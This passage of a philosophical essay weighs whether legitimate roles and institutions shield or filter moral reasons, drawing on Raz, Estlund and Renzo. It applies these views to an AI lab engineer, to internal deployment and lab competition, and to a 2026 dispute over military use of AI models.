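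Russell complains that shielding treats his three cases alike. Keen, the lawyers and Naylor all did what their roles allowed, so shielding protects them all from criticism. Yet Russell admires Keen, has mixed feelings about the lawyers and dislikes what Naylor does, and he doesn't think these reactions are only a matter of taste. Dare does set some limits, saying that lawyers owe their clients "mere-zeal", or advocacy for the client's legal rights, and not "hyper-zeal", or advocacy for whatever the client wants. Naylor offers only hyper-zeal, but he isn't a lawyer, and it is hard to deny that a lawful business may hire somebody to speak for it.

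People who argue that a role shields its holder from outside moral reasons tend to allow exceptions. Quinlan said that no role overrides honesty or the duty to avoid gratuitous hurt to others. The economist Milton Friedman told managers that their responsibility was to increase profits, but he also said that they must respect "ethical custom" as they did so. These exceptions are sensible, but they don't come from the rules of the role, so anyone who allows them needs to explain why these outside reasons count when others don't.

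### Filtering

Russell prefers a model on which a legitimate role excludes some outside reasons and leaves the rest in place. He builds it from Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In Raz's example, a soldier named Jeremy has orders to take and use a tradesman's van. When a friend gives him weighty reasons to disobey, Jeremy admits that the friend may be right but says that a subordinate doesn't get to decide what is best. He thinks he shouldn't act on the tradesman's interest in keeping his van, even if that interest outweighs the order. But Jeremy should refuse an order to torture the tradesman, because an order excludes only a limited range of reasons, and the reasons against torture are outside it.

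Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, a long critical study of Raz's idea, explains that on Raz's view requests and orders both create new reasons. If a friend had asked Jeremy to fetch the van, he would have had a reason to do it, but he could still have weighed the pros and cons. An order, by contrast, takes some of the cons out of consideration.

The excluded reasons still count. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) illustrates this with a parent who promises to choose a school based only on the child's interests. The best school is expensive and far away. The parent shouldn't let the fees or the commute guide the choice, but still has to pay the fees and make the journey. Heuer concludes that people in this position ought to do what all their reasons favor on balance and ought not to be guided by the excluded ones, and that sometimes they can't do both. Similarly, the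 tradesman's loss still counts against taking his van, even if Jeremy shouldn't act on it.

Filtering requires both qualities in the institutional condition, legitimacy and justification. A role can exclude reasons only if it is legitimate, and how much its own reasons weigh against the others that remain depends on how well justified it is. A legitimate army can therefore give Jeremy a poorly justified order that he still has to obey.

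On this model, Keen was right to leave the isotopes out of her decision, because her role was legitimate and excluded them. Russell says that if she had given in and reopened the reactor, she would have acted with good justification but without legitimacy. The lawyers' case is harder because they couldn't tell exactly what their role excluded. The professional code of the time was confusing, and they might reasonably have thought that the murders of two missing teenagers called for an exception. The current American rules are clearer and let lawyers break confidentiality to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, but Garrow's victims were already dead. Russell leans toward thinking that the lawyers had to keep the secret, and he says that their unease was appropriate because the parents' grief was still a strong reason to reveal it.

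Naylor has something weaker, which Raz called an exclusionary permission. It allows a person to disregard certain reasons but doesn't require it. Raz used the idea to explain legal rights such as free speech, which covers foolish and obnoxious remarks. When Naylor persuades state legislators to keep poison labels off cigarette packs, his role allows him to disregard smokers' health, but he could do the job without disregarding it. Critics can therefore blame him for the harm in a way they can't blame Keen for the isotope shortage. His permission also has limits, and he is careful not to tell outright lies.

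Balancing theorists reply that a person who lets her role exclude some reasons has given up moral judgment. Luban said that people whose roles come with exclusionary reasons "need not think about moral issues at all". Applbaum said that anyone in a role is also a person, and faces every reason that other people face. Russell answers that working out which reasons a role excludes takes moral judgment, and that someone who accepts a role has committed herself, as a person, to acting as it requires. The lawyers, for example, thought hard about what they owed Garrow and the parents.

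His answer is less convincing when nobody has written down what a role excludes. Keen could point to a statute, but someone with a vague job description can persuade herself that her role excludes whatever she would rather not think about. Russell warns that people exaggerate the scope of their filters, but he offers no general method for determining that scope and doubts one exists.

Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, objects that people never need exclusionary reasons to deliberate well. Jeremy, for example, might weigh his orders against other reasons. Because armies need discipline, an order outweighs a man's interest in his van, but not the reasons against torture, so Jeremy gets the right answer both times without excluding anything. This account doesn't match what Jeremy says about himself, or what Keen said about isotopes, and Russell puts a lot of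 weight on how people in roles describe their own thinking. But people can be wrong about what makes their decisions right. If Himma is correct, anyone who filters could reach the same decisions by balancing, and showing that her lab is legitimate wouldn't help the engineer unless she could also show that it does enough good.

### If the lab is legitimate

Suppose first that the engineer's lab is legitimate.

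On the balancing model, this doesn't help her. She has to weigh the good her work does against the danger to the patients. Under Luban's test, she also has to compare what the lab would lose if she stopped with what her stopping would achieve. Losing one engineer would hardly affect a large lab, but the patients might not gain much either if a colleague took over her work the next morning. The result could go either way, depending on facts about the model and the lab, but the danger to the patients always counts in the comparison.

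Her position is strongest under the shielding model. If the lab's rules make her responsible for training and the committee responsible for release, she may continue her work, and her friend should take any complaint to whoever wrote the rules. But this protects her only if she follows all the rules. If the lab also requires staff to report dangerous test results and she hasn't reported hers, she can't use the other rules to defend her silence.

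On the filtering model, the answer depends on which considerations the engineer's role excludes. A legitimate lab can probably ask her to disregard her opinion that the launch date is foolish or the price too high, but it is much less clear that it can ask her to disregard a possible attack on a hospital. Even defense lawyers, who have an unusually strong duty of confidentiality, have an exception for reasonably certain death or injury. The harm the engineer fears may never happen, but it would still be odd if a new and loosely defined role in a technology company excluded more than a defense lawyer's does.

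Business ethics raises the same doubt. Russell considers Joseph Heath's theory the best example of filtering in that field. Heath lets managers set aside compassion and fairness in order to compete, because competition makes markets efficient. They may cut prices even if this hurts family shops, but they may not agree with rivals to keep prices high, because that defeats the purpose of having a market. A lab that profits from a product while hospitals bear the cost of its misuse isn't obviously making the market more efficient, so Heath's reasons for letting managers ignore fairness don't show that the engineer may ignore the patients.

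Her role might also only permit her to leave the hospitals out, not require it. Then she would be in Naylor's position, within her rights but open to her friend's criticism. Even if her role requires her to leave them out, the danger still counts against what she is doing, as the tradesman's loss counts against taking his van. Filtering therefore answers Applbaum's problem of restricted reasons better than his problem of permissible violation. It can explain why she shouldn't be guided by the danger to the patients, but they still have a complaint about what she helps to make.

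### If the lab is not legitimate

If a lab does some good but isn't legitimate, the shielding and filtering models both reduce to balancing. On the shielding model, Russell says, an illegitimate role has no shield and gives its holder at most some additional reasons to weigh against all the others. On the filtering model, an illegitimate role can't exclude anything, so its holder has to weigh every reason. The balancing model doesn't change, because it never relied on legitimacy.

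If Jeremy's commander were really the leader of a gang in stolen uniforms, and Jeremy found this out before taking the van, he could no longer say that it isn't for him to decide. He might still be right to take the van, for example to drive an injured child to a doctor, but the child's injury would justify taking it, not the order.

Similarly, the engineer can no longer exclude the danger to hospitals from her decision on the grounds that other people decide whether to release the model. She has to weigh that danger herself. She may count the benefits of her work, including any that the lab can produce only because its staff divide the work. If the lab is well justified, these benefits might be enough to make it right for her to keep training the model. But she would then have to argue that her work is worth the risk to patients, and she would need evidence about both the risk and the benefits.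 If the lab is also poorly justified, her role gives her very little to weigh against the danger.

The harder it is for an institution to be legitimate, the more often roles fall back to balancing. Russell sets a low standard and thinks that most of the institutions people live with are legitimate but imperfect. Simmons requires a state to have the consent of each person over whom it claims authority, and few states could show that they have it. If filtering required legitimacy of that kind, even Keen would have had trouble showing that her role excluded the isotopes. Anyone who defends Keen by filtering therefore needs a lower standard than Simmons's, and has to say whether a frontier lab meets it too.

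The engineer can still defer to the release committee as a source of expert advice, which Moore distinguishes from orders, whether or not the lab is legitimate. A weather forecaster who predicts rain changes what people should believe about the weather, but not their reasons for or against a picnic. If the committee knows more than she does about how criminals would use the model, its opinion is good evidence about the danger, and she should give it weight. That depends on what the committee knows, so she should at least find out whether its members have seen the test results that worry her.

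## What a legitimate institution can license

Even if the engineer could prove that her lab is legitimate, she would still have to show that a legitimate institution can make it permissible to help build something she expects criminals to use against hospitals. Applbaum doubts that institutions have this power, partly because a rule-maker can be right to allow an act that is still wrong to do. A legislature is probably right not to ban cruel remarks at funerals, since the police would enforce the ban badly, but a man who tells the widow that her husband never loved her still wrongs her. Courts may also be right to give lawyers wide latitude in cross-examination, because judges can seldom tell in advance which witnesses are lying. But a lawyer who makes a witness she knows is truthful look like a liar can't defend herself by saying that the rule is a good one, because the rule left that choice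 to her.

These rules only permit people to act. Institutions also give orders, and some of these come from a careful attempt to answer the same moral question that troubles the recipient. The philosopher David Estlund argues in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007) that such an order can make it right, and even obligatory, to do what would otherwise be wrong.

### The jailer and the executioner

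A jailer named Jason has watched a man's trial on television and knows that the jury ignored evidence clearing the man and wrongly convicted him. But the trial's rules were fair, everyone followed them, and the jurors honestly tried to presume the man innocent. The sentence is twenty years. Jason could let the man escape, and nobody would know he had done it on purpose. Estlund thinks that Jason may lock the man up and has a duty to.

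For readers who disagree, Estlund offers a second version in which the convict really did embezzle $1,000 but got twenty years, when anything over five would be morally indefensible. Estlund finds it clear that Jason may hold him for the full sentence, even though the convict no longer deserves to be in prison after the fifth year. Some readers will still side with the convict, because fifteen extra years is a large part of a person's life. But most of them would probably hesitate to let every jailer in the country release whichever prisoners he thought had served enough.

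On this view both convicts are wronged, but Jason doesn't act wrongly by carrying out the sentence. The verdict doesn't have to change his mind, either. Even a well-run trial can reach the wrong verdict, and someone who grew up with the defendant may have better evidence about him than the jury did. The verdict is more than expert advice, because Jason should carry out the sentence even if he still believes, correctly, that it is a mistake.

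The verdict has this force because of how the court reached it. Estlund imagines replacing the trial with a vote in which people vote for any reason they like, such as getting rid of a business rival or pursuing a family feud. This procedure is fair in one sense, because everybody gets one vote, including the defendant, but nobody is trying to find out whether he committed the crime. Jason could no longer say that he carries out the punishment while others determine guilt. Estlund's "honest mistake standard" therefore requires orders to come from an honest and competent effort to inflict harm only when it is just, with some tendency to succeed. Sanson often took his orders from regimes that made no such effort.

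Even orders that meet this standard are binding only within limits. Jason must not torture prisoners or boil them in oil, because these punishments would be wrong even if the prisoners were guilty. More generally, Estlund gives an authority a "range of error". Its orders don't bind if they are not even close to what would be just on the facts as it sees them, or if its view of the facts is not even close to reasonable. If justice requires that prisoners get three meals a day and an army orders two, that may be close enough that its soldiers should comply. Estlund concedes that "not even close" is vague, and he doesn't try to say exactly where the range ends.

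Jason may also contest the order, and perhaps he has to, but once a responsible process has considered his protest and stood by its decision, he must comply. He may resign if he gives due notice. Estlund is more doubtful about quitting on the spot to avoid this one prisoner, because if Jason may do that, so may his replacement, and then nobody has a duty to carry out a sentence that the court had the right to impose. This argument is weaker than it seems, since an institution can excuse individuals and still get its work done, as hospitals do when doctors object to certain procedures and others are scheduled instead. Estlund grants that prisons should make humane provision for jailers who can't bear to carry out an unjust sentence, but he thinks this doesn't settle what those jailers ought to do.

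Jason might also have seen the crime himself and know that someone else did it. Estlund leaves open whether Jason may refuse if the court heard his testimony and convicted the man anyway. An exception this narrow wouldn't undo the argument, because jailers would still have to carry out other sentences they think unjust.

In a harder case, Elizabeth, who runs executions for the state of Texas, can see that a condemned man is innocent, and she could rig the switch to fail. His trial was fair and nobody behaved badly. Estlund assumes for the sake of argument that death can be a just punishment for some crimes, and he concludes that Elizabeth is permitted to kill the man and can even have a duty to do so.

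Jeff McMahan, a philosopher of war whom Estlund quotes, had already rejected this kind of argument. He thinks some acts are so wrong that they remain impermissible even when a just and important institution demands them. On his view, officials may have no right to punish a person they know to be innocent, and they certainly have no right to execute him. Estlund replies that McMahan must either accept that Jason should ignore the verdict too or explain why a death sentence releases officials from their duty and a long prison sentence doesn't.

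McMahan can explain this fairly naturally. A court's authority may be enough to justify keeping an innocent man in prison but not killing him. The two harms differ in degree, but a difference in degree can be enough to put killing beyond what the court's authority justifies. Estlund (2025) later claimed less, saying in *The Weight of Authority in War* that neither his view of what commands can permit nor the opposing view is obvious or absurd. Jason's case is good evidence that an institution can license some wrongs, but Elizabeth's gives little support for thinking it can license the gravest ones.

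### The soldier

Both cases lead up to that of a soldier whose country orders him into an unjust war. Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century theologian, held that nobody may kill an innocent person on any authority, so a soldier who can see that a war is unjust must refuse to fight. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer holds soldiers responsible only for how they fight, so he thinks even Erwin Rommel, one of Hitler's generals, did no wrong by taking part in the war. Estlund takes a position in between, that a soldier should fight in an unjust war if his country's political process is properly addressing whether the war is just. This argument doesn't cover Rommel, who had no decent reason to believe that anyone in Hitler's government was addressing that question.

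Vitoria thought a king deciding alone would make mistakes and should consult many others. A council of the wisest people might make even fewer, but people reasonably disagree about who is wise. Catholics might name the pope and his advisers, while John Stuart Mill might prefer the educated. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and that rule by the wise can't have one. He therefore looks to certain kinds of democratic decision, with free and often adversarial debate. A soldier should worry if the government restricts debate or deceives the public, or if the people who are eager for war have far more power than everyone else.

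Estlund applies this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, imagining a soldier who believes, with good reason, that Iraq poses no significant threat. He assumes for the sake of the example that the American political system meets the honest mistake standard. If the government's view of the threat is wrong but not too unreasonable, the soldier should fight. If the soldier believes that the government's claims are utterly irrational or disingenuous, he may be free, or even obliged, to refuse.

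Soldiers also have a larger role than jailers in contesting decisions. A jailer's opinion of a verdict adds little to what the court already knows. But soldiers often have information about a conflict that citizens need to hear, and a government that silences them may damage the process its authority depends on. The same would apply to any organization whose staff know more about a danger than the people who decide what to do about it.

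### Renzo's presumption

On Estlund's view, a soldier may have to fight even when he is quite sure that the war is unjust. Renzo (2018), in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*, gives the order less force, arguing that an order from a legitimate state creates a pro tanto duty, a real duty that a weightier one can override. Someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch and then comes across an injured stranger still has a duty to the friend, but a stronger one to the stranger.

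This comparison also helps answer Wasserman's objection that the Lake Pleasant lawyers' silence did nothing for criminal defense as an institution. One broken promise doesn't endanger the practice of promising, but people still have a duty to keep each one. Renzo thinks the duty to obey a legitimate state works the same way, so a soldier can't escape it by pointing out that the army would survive without her.

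On Raz's original account, an order excludes some of the reasons against obeying it. Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, describes a weaker effect, a presumption in favor of excluding them. The presumption lapses when a soldier has a justified and sufficiently confident belief that the state has made a mistake. She may then weigh the lives of the people she would kill against her duty to obey, and their lives will normally outweigh it. Without such a belief, she may not weigh them and has to fight even if the war is unjust. Renzo compares her to a judge who has to acquit a defendant because the judge knows of his guilt only from evidence thrown out on procedural grounds.

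The state must be legitimate, which for Renzo requires it to be at least minimally just, and it must be acting in good faith. If it knows that a war is unjust, it can't create even a weak duty to fight in it. Promises have the same limit. Suppose a man promises to turn on a friend's garden sprinklers and later realizes that this will electrocute the friend's neighbor. He had a duty to keep the promise, but a weightier duty has overridden it. If he had known about the danger when he made the promise, he would never have had a duty to keep it.

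Renzo doesn't expect people to investigate every order, since they would then gain little from having an authority. Usually it is enough to take a quick look and stay open to the possibility of a mistake. A driver at a red light on an empty road at night, with a clear view in every direction, can easily reach the threshold. But if a mistake could cause grave injustice and people have reason to suspect the authority is biased or prone to error, they have a duty to scrutinize its decision. The more likely the mistake and the more serious the injustice, the more scrutiny they owe. So someone who avoids looking for fear of what he might find has failed in this duty, whatever he ends up believing.

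Critics disagree about whether this threshold is too high or too low. Kutz (2025), in *Soldiers and Moral Tragedy*, thinks soldiers will hardly ever reach it. He describes Jose, a volunteer from a reasonably just country who knows that a war's legality is disputed. Jose looks into the dispute, finds enough support for his government's position, and goes to war. Since the government has an answer to every criticism, nearly every soldier in his place will do the same. Kutz thinks the model works better for orders about how to fight. The army has taught Jose the rule against shelling a working hospital, so he can tell that an order to do it is illegal, but rules about when to start a war are seldom so clear.

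Christiano (2025) raises the opposite worry in *War, Legitimacy, and Democracy*. Suppose a majority thinks that a probable future attack justifies striking first, while a minority would require near certainty. They debate this thoroughly and the majority wins the vote. Members of the minority may be justified and confident in their view, so Renzo's account seems to release all of them from the duty to obey, even though losing a vote is an ordinary part of democracy.

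Estlund suggests a helpful explanation of the exception. Perhaps people may disobey only if they have reason to think that the decision-makers missed something, and that anyone who had considered it would have had no excuse for making the same decision. Christiano's minority would have to go along because it has nothing new to tell the majority, but a soldier who has seen for herself that a supposed missile factory is a dairy would not have to. This test seems better than asking people how confident they are, since stubborn people are often confident without good reason.

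A more serious objection is that Renzo's threshold doesn't depend on how terrible the mistake would be. Estlund imagines a soldier who would contribute to the collapse of civilization by obeying, when very little would be lost if she disobeyed. If she believed this correctly and for good reasons, but lacked the extra confidence Renzo requires, she would have to obey. Estlund thinks nobody should accept that. Renzo replies that some wars may be necessary to prevent the collapse of civilization, and that a state couldn't fight them if soldiers were free to refuse whenever they had some reason for doubt. His reply works when refusing could be as disastrous as obeying, but in Estlund's example very little would be lost by refusing.

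### People outside the authority

Jason can justify himself to the innocent convict by pointing out that they live under the same legal system. If that system can oblige Jason to keep the man in his cell, it can arguably oblige the man to stay there. A soldier can't give this justification to the people he attacks, because they owe his government no obedience. Renzo thinks this makes the soldier's obedience harder to defend, and he doubts that a conclusion about jailers applies to soldiers.

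The difficulty also arises in peacetime. Renzo imagines a state that requires its citizens to dispose of toxic substances in a way that unjustly harms the citizens of another state. A worker who follows the rule can at least tell people in her own country that they share a government, and that it had to settle on some method of disposal. But the waste harms people across the border, who never had to accept that government's decisions.

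Renzo still thinks people in the worker's position can have a duty to obey, as long as the presumption holds. States protect everyone from the dangers of living without a common authority, and they can't do this if their citizens treat every order as a suggestion. In Christiano's account of the argument, foreigners benefit too, because legitimate states seldom fight unjust wars and the alternative is fighting among groups that care less about justice. Christiano doubts that this is the right comparison, since one could instead imagine a world in which states can oblige people to fight only in justified wars. Renzo answers that people would then have to decide whether each order was correct before they knew whether it was binding, and they need an authority largely because they disagree about what is correct.

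Christiano holds that citizens who lose a fair vote owe it to one another to go along with the result. But foreigners took no part in the vote, and going along with it doesn't treat them as equals. He concludes that a citizen who thinks the war unjust faces a real dilemma, because she has duties both to her fellow citizens and to the war's victims. Renzo tests this by asking whether each group could fairly complain if she decided against them. The victims plainly could, but her fellow citizens could hardly complain that she had disobeyed an order she was confident was seriously unjust. Renzo seems to be right. Even if a fair vote gives insiders reasons to accept its result, it doesn't give any to the people they harm.

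Even when an order justifies what someone did, he may still owe something to his victims. Kutz imagines Jose, years later, meeting a villager named Hana, whose husband he killed. Jose could truthfully tell her that his government was legitimate, that his president sent him, and that according to the newspapers her own government had invited the troops. But he couldn't add that he bears no blame and that she should take her objections to the president. Estlund nearly lets him say this, because he assigns the wrong to the state. Renzo thinks that even though Jose was right to obey, he should feel regret and perhaps offer Hana an apology or compensation, as a truck driver should after an accident that wasn't his fault.

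### How far authority extends

Renzo treats legitimacy as something a state has or lacks as a whole. Christiano proposes judging it domain by domain, so that a state that persecutes a minority might still be able to oblige its citizens to resist an invader. Renzo replies that a state's activities can't be separated so neatly, since the taxes that pay for the army also pay for the persecution. He adds that doing some good isn't enough for authority. A mob family may protect a city from other criminals and feed the hungry, and people may have good reasons to do what it asks, but it has no right to their obedience.

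The mob is a poor match for Christiano's state, because nobody thinks the mob had any authority. Renzo can also accept Christiano's proposal as a reminder that even an institution that is legitimate on the whole has authority over only some matters. For example, a court may send a thief to prison but may not choose his wife.

Estlund uses an invented war to ask whether authority can matter even when lives are at stake. Crushia has invaded Nukraine with an army made up mostly of conscripts. Each conscript causes on average fewer than 0.45 deaths or severe injuries over the whole war, and most of the time threatens nobody. If preventing other deaths and injuries were the only justification for killing, Nukraine would effectively have to surrender, which Estlund expects many readers to find implausible. He also thinks a vigilante might not be permitted to kill the same invaders. If so, a Nukrainian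 soldier is permitted to kill them because he is following orders.

According to Renzo, this confuses a condition for being allowed to do something with a reason to do it. In many countries people have to be eighteen to drink legally, but turning eighteen isn't a reason to drink. Nukraine's reason to fight is that losing control of their country would seriously harm its people. Disobedience doesn't in itself harm anyone, so Renzo thinks the value of obedience can never outweigh an innocent life. A soldier is obliged to obey because she has a duty to support just institutions that do morally necessary work, and that duty limits which reasons she may weigh. Like reaching the drinking age, meeting the institutional condition may remove an obstacle to the act without giving anyone a reason for it.

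### Tests for any institution

These arguments suggest five tests for an institution that claims to license otherwise wrongful acts.

1. Someone in it must make a competent effort to answer the moral question that the act raises. A process that answers a different question, such as who is popular or what will sell, doesn't count, even if it is fair.
2. It must act in good faith. If the people in charge know that the act would be a serious injustice, their order creates no duty.
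3. People who receive its orders must have a way to contest them, and the people who decide must consider the objections and any new evidence.
4. Its authority must have limits, so that some orders have no force whatever process they came from. These limits should be clear enough for people to recognize such an order when they get one.
5. It must have something to say to the people it harms who never had to accept its decisions.

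An institution that fails either of the first two tests can't license the act under Estlund's or Renzo's account. If McMahan is right, passing all five tests may still not be enough when the harm is grave.

Estlund, Renzo, Christiano and Kutz all write about states, and companies differ from states in ways that weaken the argument. Imagine a department store that holds a scrupulous hearing for a suspected shoplifter, with evidence, an advocate and an appeal, and then orders a guard to lock him in the basement for a month. Even if the hearing were fairer than most criminal trials and the man were guilty, it would be wrong for the guard to obey, because the store has no right to imprison anyone. Estlund starts with an authority whose orders would be binding if it had the facts right, and argues that its honest mistakes can be binding too. The store's order wouldn't be binding even if it had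 the facts right, so his argument doesn't apply to it.

The analogy with states is weakest for outsiders. The people a court wrongly convicts usually live under its authority, but hardly anyone outside a company has a duty to accept its decisions about how much danger they should live with. Almost everyone the company might injure is therefore in the position of the people across the border in the toxic waste example. The company can't easily give them Renzo's answer either, because that answer depends on morally necessary work that only a common authority can do. If it appeals instead to its experts' care and superior knowledge, it relies on a kind of justification that Estlund rejects even for governments, because people can reasonably disagree about who is wise.

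A company can sometimes rely on a state's authority instead. Suppose a chemist at a drug company worries about a side effect, and a government regulator has already examined it and judged the risk acceptable. If she keeps working on the drug, she can point to a decision by an institution that has authority over the patients as well as her employer. But this helps her only if the regulator had the evidence that worries her and was responsible for weighing it.

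## Which institution stands behind the builder–deployer split

When the engineer says that other people decide on release, she is probably thinking of her lab's committee. But a bank or an army may also buy access to the model she trains. Each of these deployers makes a different decision for her, and each needs a different institution to give it the right to decide.

### Three ways to divide the work

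Inside the lab, researchers train the model and executives approve its release. Both groups work for one company, which defined their roles and can change them. So this division of roles can make an action permissible only if the company itself is justified or legitimate. Dividing the work may make the company more careful, but it can't give the company rights it lacked. A landlord who has no right to read his tenants' letters doesn't gain that right by having one employee unlock the flats and another read the letters.

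A contract divides the work between the lab and its customers. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that an organization that uses a model for something consequential should normally have the final say, because it authorizes the action and answers for the results. A lab may know its model better than a bank that uses it, but the lab doesn't know the bank's contracts or approval rules, and it doesn't pay when a loan goes wrong. If the lab had the final say, it would have what Wang calls "authority without consequence". He would still let labs hold back models with dangerous capabilities.

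Wang is promoting a control system he designed for such organizations, but his reasoning is sensible enough in the bank's case. It is much weaker in the engineer's. When a criminal buys access to the model and attacks a hospital, the patients bear the consequences, not the criminal or the careless software firm that resold him the access. If the right to decide belongs to whoever bears the consequences, customers have no special claim to it when the harm falls on outsiders.

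The contract also doesn't ensure that anyone knows both how the model was built and how it is used. *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (Widder, 2023) summarizes interviews that Widder and Dawn Nafus held with 27 practitioners, from data labelers to people who build finished products. Programmers like modular systems because nobody has to understand how every part works. But someone who doesn't know how a component was made, or where it will end up, also can't answer the ethical questions about it. The bank can't inspect the training data, and the lab never sees the loan applications, so each can honestly say that it lacked information it needed. Unless one of them has to ask the other, nobody can notice that the model turns down applicants from certain neighborhoods.

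The builders rely on the authority of a state rather than that of the lab. Unlike a bank or an AI company, a state can claim a right to decide for people who never signed an agreement with it.

### When the lab is its own deployer

A lab can also use a model without releasing it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to appear inside labs first, largely because these systems can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. A lab that automates its research can extend its lead over its rivals and may then prefer to keep its best system to itself, so some systems might never be released.

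When a lab uses its own model internally, the split between lab and customer disappears. An engineer can't point to the judgment of a bank or a government, because the lab both builds the model and decides how to use it. Even the division between researchers and executives may become unclear. An engineer who trains a model in the spring and has it write the code for the next training run in the summer is both a builder and a user of that model. The release committee may never discuss this use because nothing is being released.

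An engineer whose model stays inside the lab could still rely on someone else's decision if the lab had made someone responsible for deciding what its unreleased models may do. For this, Stix and colleagues recommend a board to oversee decisions about internal deployment and a team to supervise the systems. They wrote in 2025 that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, though they acknowledged how little outsiders know about it. Any such arrangement belongs entirely to the lab, so the engineer can't rely on a customer's legitimacy and the lab itself must be legitimate.

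### The competitive market

A lab with no special authority might still claim the same right to compete as any other company. Businesses take customers from one another and sometimes ruin their rivals, and most people accept this because they think competition benefits everyone in the end.

Applbaum finds three images in arguments of this kind. The first is specialization, as in the moral division of labor. The second is a carefully balanced contest between adversaries, such as a prosecutor and a defense attorney, in which the result goes wrong if either side stops trying. The third is Adam Smith's invisible hand, where competition is so strong that nobody has any real discretion and replacing one seller with another doesn't change the outcome.

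People who defend an AI race tend to switch between the second and third images, which are incompatible. If a lab has to race because a reckless rival would otherwise win, the outcome depends on that lab's actions, so it can't also claim to be an interchangeable part of a market that nobody controls. The invisible hand is also a poor description of an industry in which a few companies train the most capable models. The problem with the image of balance is that rival labs compete for customers and talent, but none of them competes on behalf of the patients.

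People often say that in competitive markets, things go best if every company looks after its own profit. This is the strongest of the claims that Applbaum distinguishes. A safety-minded lab that joins the race to keep up with careless rivals is closer to making the conditional claim that, since some labs are racing, it is best that all of them do. The weakest claim is only that other institutions will contain the damage. Someone who makes this claim has a reason to keep the race legal, but still has to name the institution and show that it can contain the damage.

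Applbaum's most promising argument for some hard dealing relies on fair play, the principle that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should accept their share of its burdens. A shop that enjoys the freedom to undercut its neighbors therefore can't complain much when one of them undercuts it. The same applies to rival labs that lose customers, but not to the patients, who never entered the competition.

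### Heath's conditions

Joseph Heath, whose theory of business Russell used as an example of filtering, makes the most careful version of the market argument in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), where he calls it the market failures approach. Heath thinks the pursuit of profit has no moral standing of its own. Societies allow it because competition, under the right conditions, moves goods and labor to where people value them most. Under the conditions economists consider ideal, buyers know what they are getting, no company is big enough to set prices, and anyone who imposes a cost on others has to pay for it.

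The law secures these conditions only roughly, and Heath holds that managers have a duty not to exploit the gaps. For example, a paint manufacturer may undercut its rivals, but it may not save money by dumping solvents in a river, even if dumping is legal. The price of its paint would then be too low, because it would not reflect the harm to people downstream.

A frontier lab's risks to outsiders can work the same way. Suppose releasing a model would produce $300 million in benefits, all of which go to the lab, but has a 1 percent chance of leading to attacks that cost hospitals and patients $50 billion. The expected damage is 0.01 × $50 billion, or $500 million. A lab that had to pay for the damage would hold the model back, while one that didn't would release it and make $300 million. On Heath's account, the second lab has no permission to make that profit, because it comes from a risk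 that other people bear without compensation.

Racing between labs makes this worse. If the first lab to automate its own research can stay ahead, as Stix and colleagues fear, a lab that spends an extra week on testing may lose that lead. Each lab therefore has a reason to skip the week, because the others might. Skipping it gets the model to customers sooner but leaves outsiders with more of the risk.

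Regulation and liability can supply part of what the market lacks. If courts make labs pay for the damage their models cause, the lab in the example has to bear the $500 million itself. Many industries that once harmed outsiders freely now pay for much of the harm or take precautions against it. But liability works only up to what a company can pay. If the lab has assets of $20 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected bill falls to $200 million and the release looks profitable again. Compulsory insurance could close the gap if an insurer were willing to cover the full $50 billion. Courts would also have to trace an attack to a particular model, and compensation can't undo a patient's death.

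Regulators can instead require precautions before a release, which doesn't depend on anyone's assets. The engineer is then relying on legislators and regulators, rather than the market, to have decided how much danger patients should live with.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one of the conditions for an efficient market fails, meeting more of the others doesn't necessarily improve the outcome. A lab that restrains itself might lose its customers to a worse one. This may be a good reason for it to keep competing, but the lab needs evidence that this would happen if it stopped. Such evidence still wouldn't show that market competition permits anyone to endanger the patients.

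### The 2026 dispute over military use

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, whose model Claude already ran on the government's classified networks, wanted to keep two exceptions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained them on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

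He ruled out mass surveillance of Americans as incompatible with democratic values. He said that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also ruled out fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. He granted that they might one day be vital to national defense, but said current models weren't reliable enough and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it could choose other contractors.

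The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and gave it six months to transfer its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Breaking Defense quoted Hegseth's demand for "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic’s models for every LAWFUL purpose".

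OpenAI reached its own deal with the department that same day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists OpenAI's three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But OpenAI also agreed to let the department use its models for "all lawful purposes". It said it would protect its red lines by providing the models only through the cloud, keeping control of its safety systems and involving its own cleared staff. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, State Department official Jeremy Lewin said Anthropic had rejected the same compromise. OpenAI said it didn't know why Anthropic couldn't reach the deal, and it opposed the supply chain designation.

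Supporters of the department worried about depending on a supplier that could refuse its requests. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a vendor creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical technology. This concern is serious because an officer who has planned an evacuation around a piece of software needs to know that it will still work on the day.

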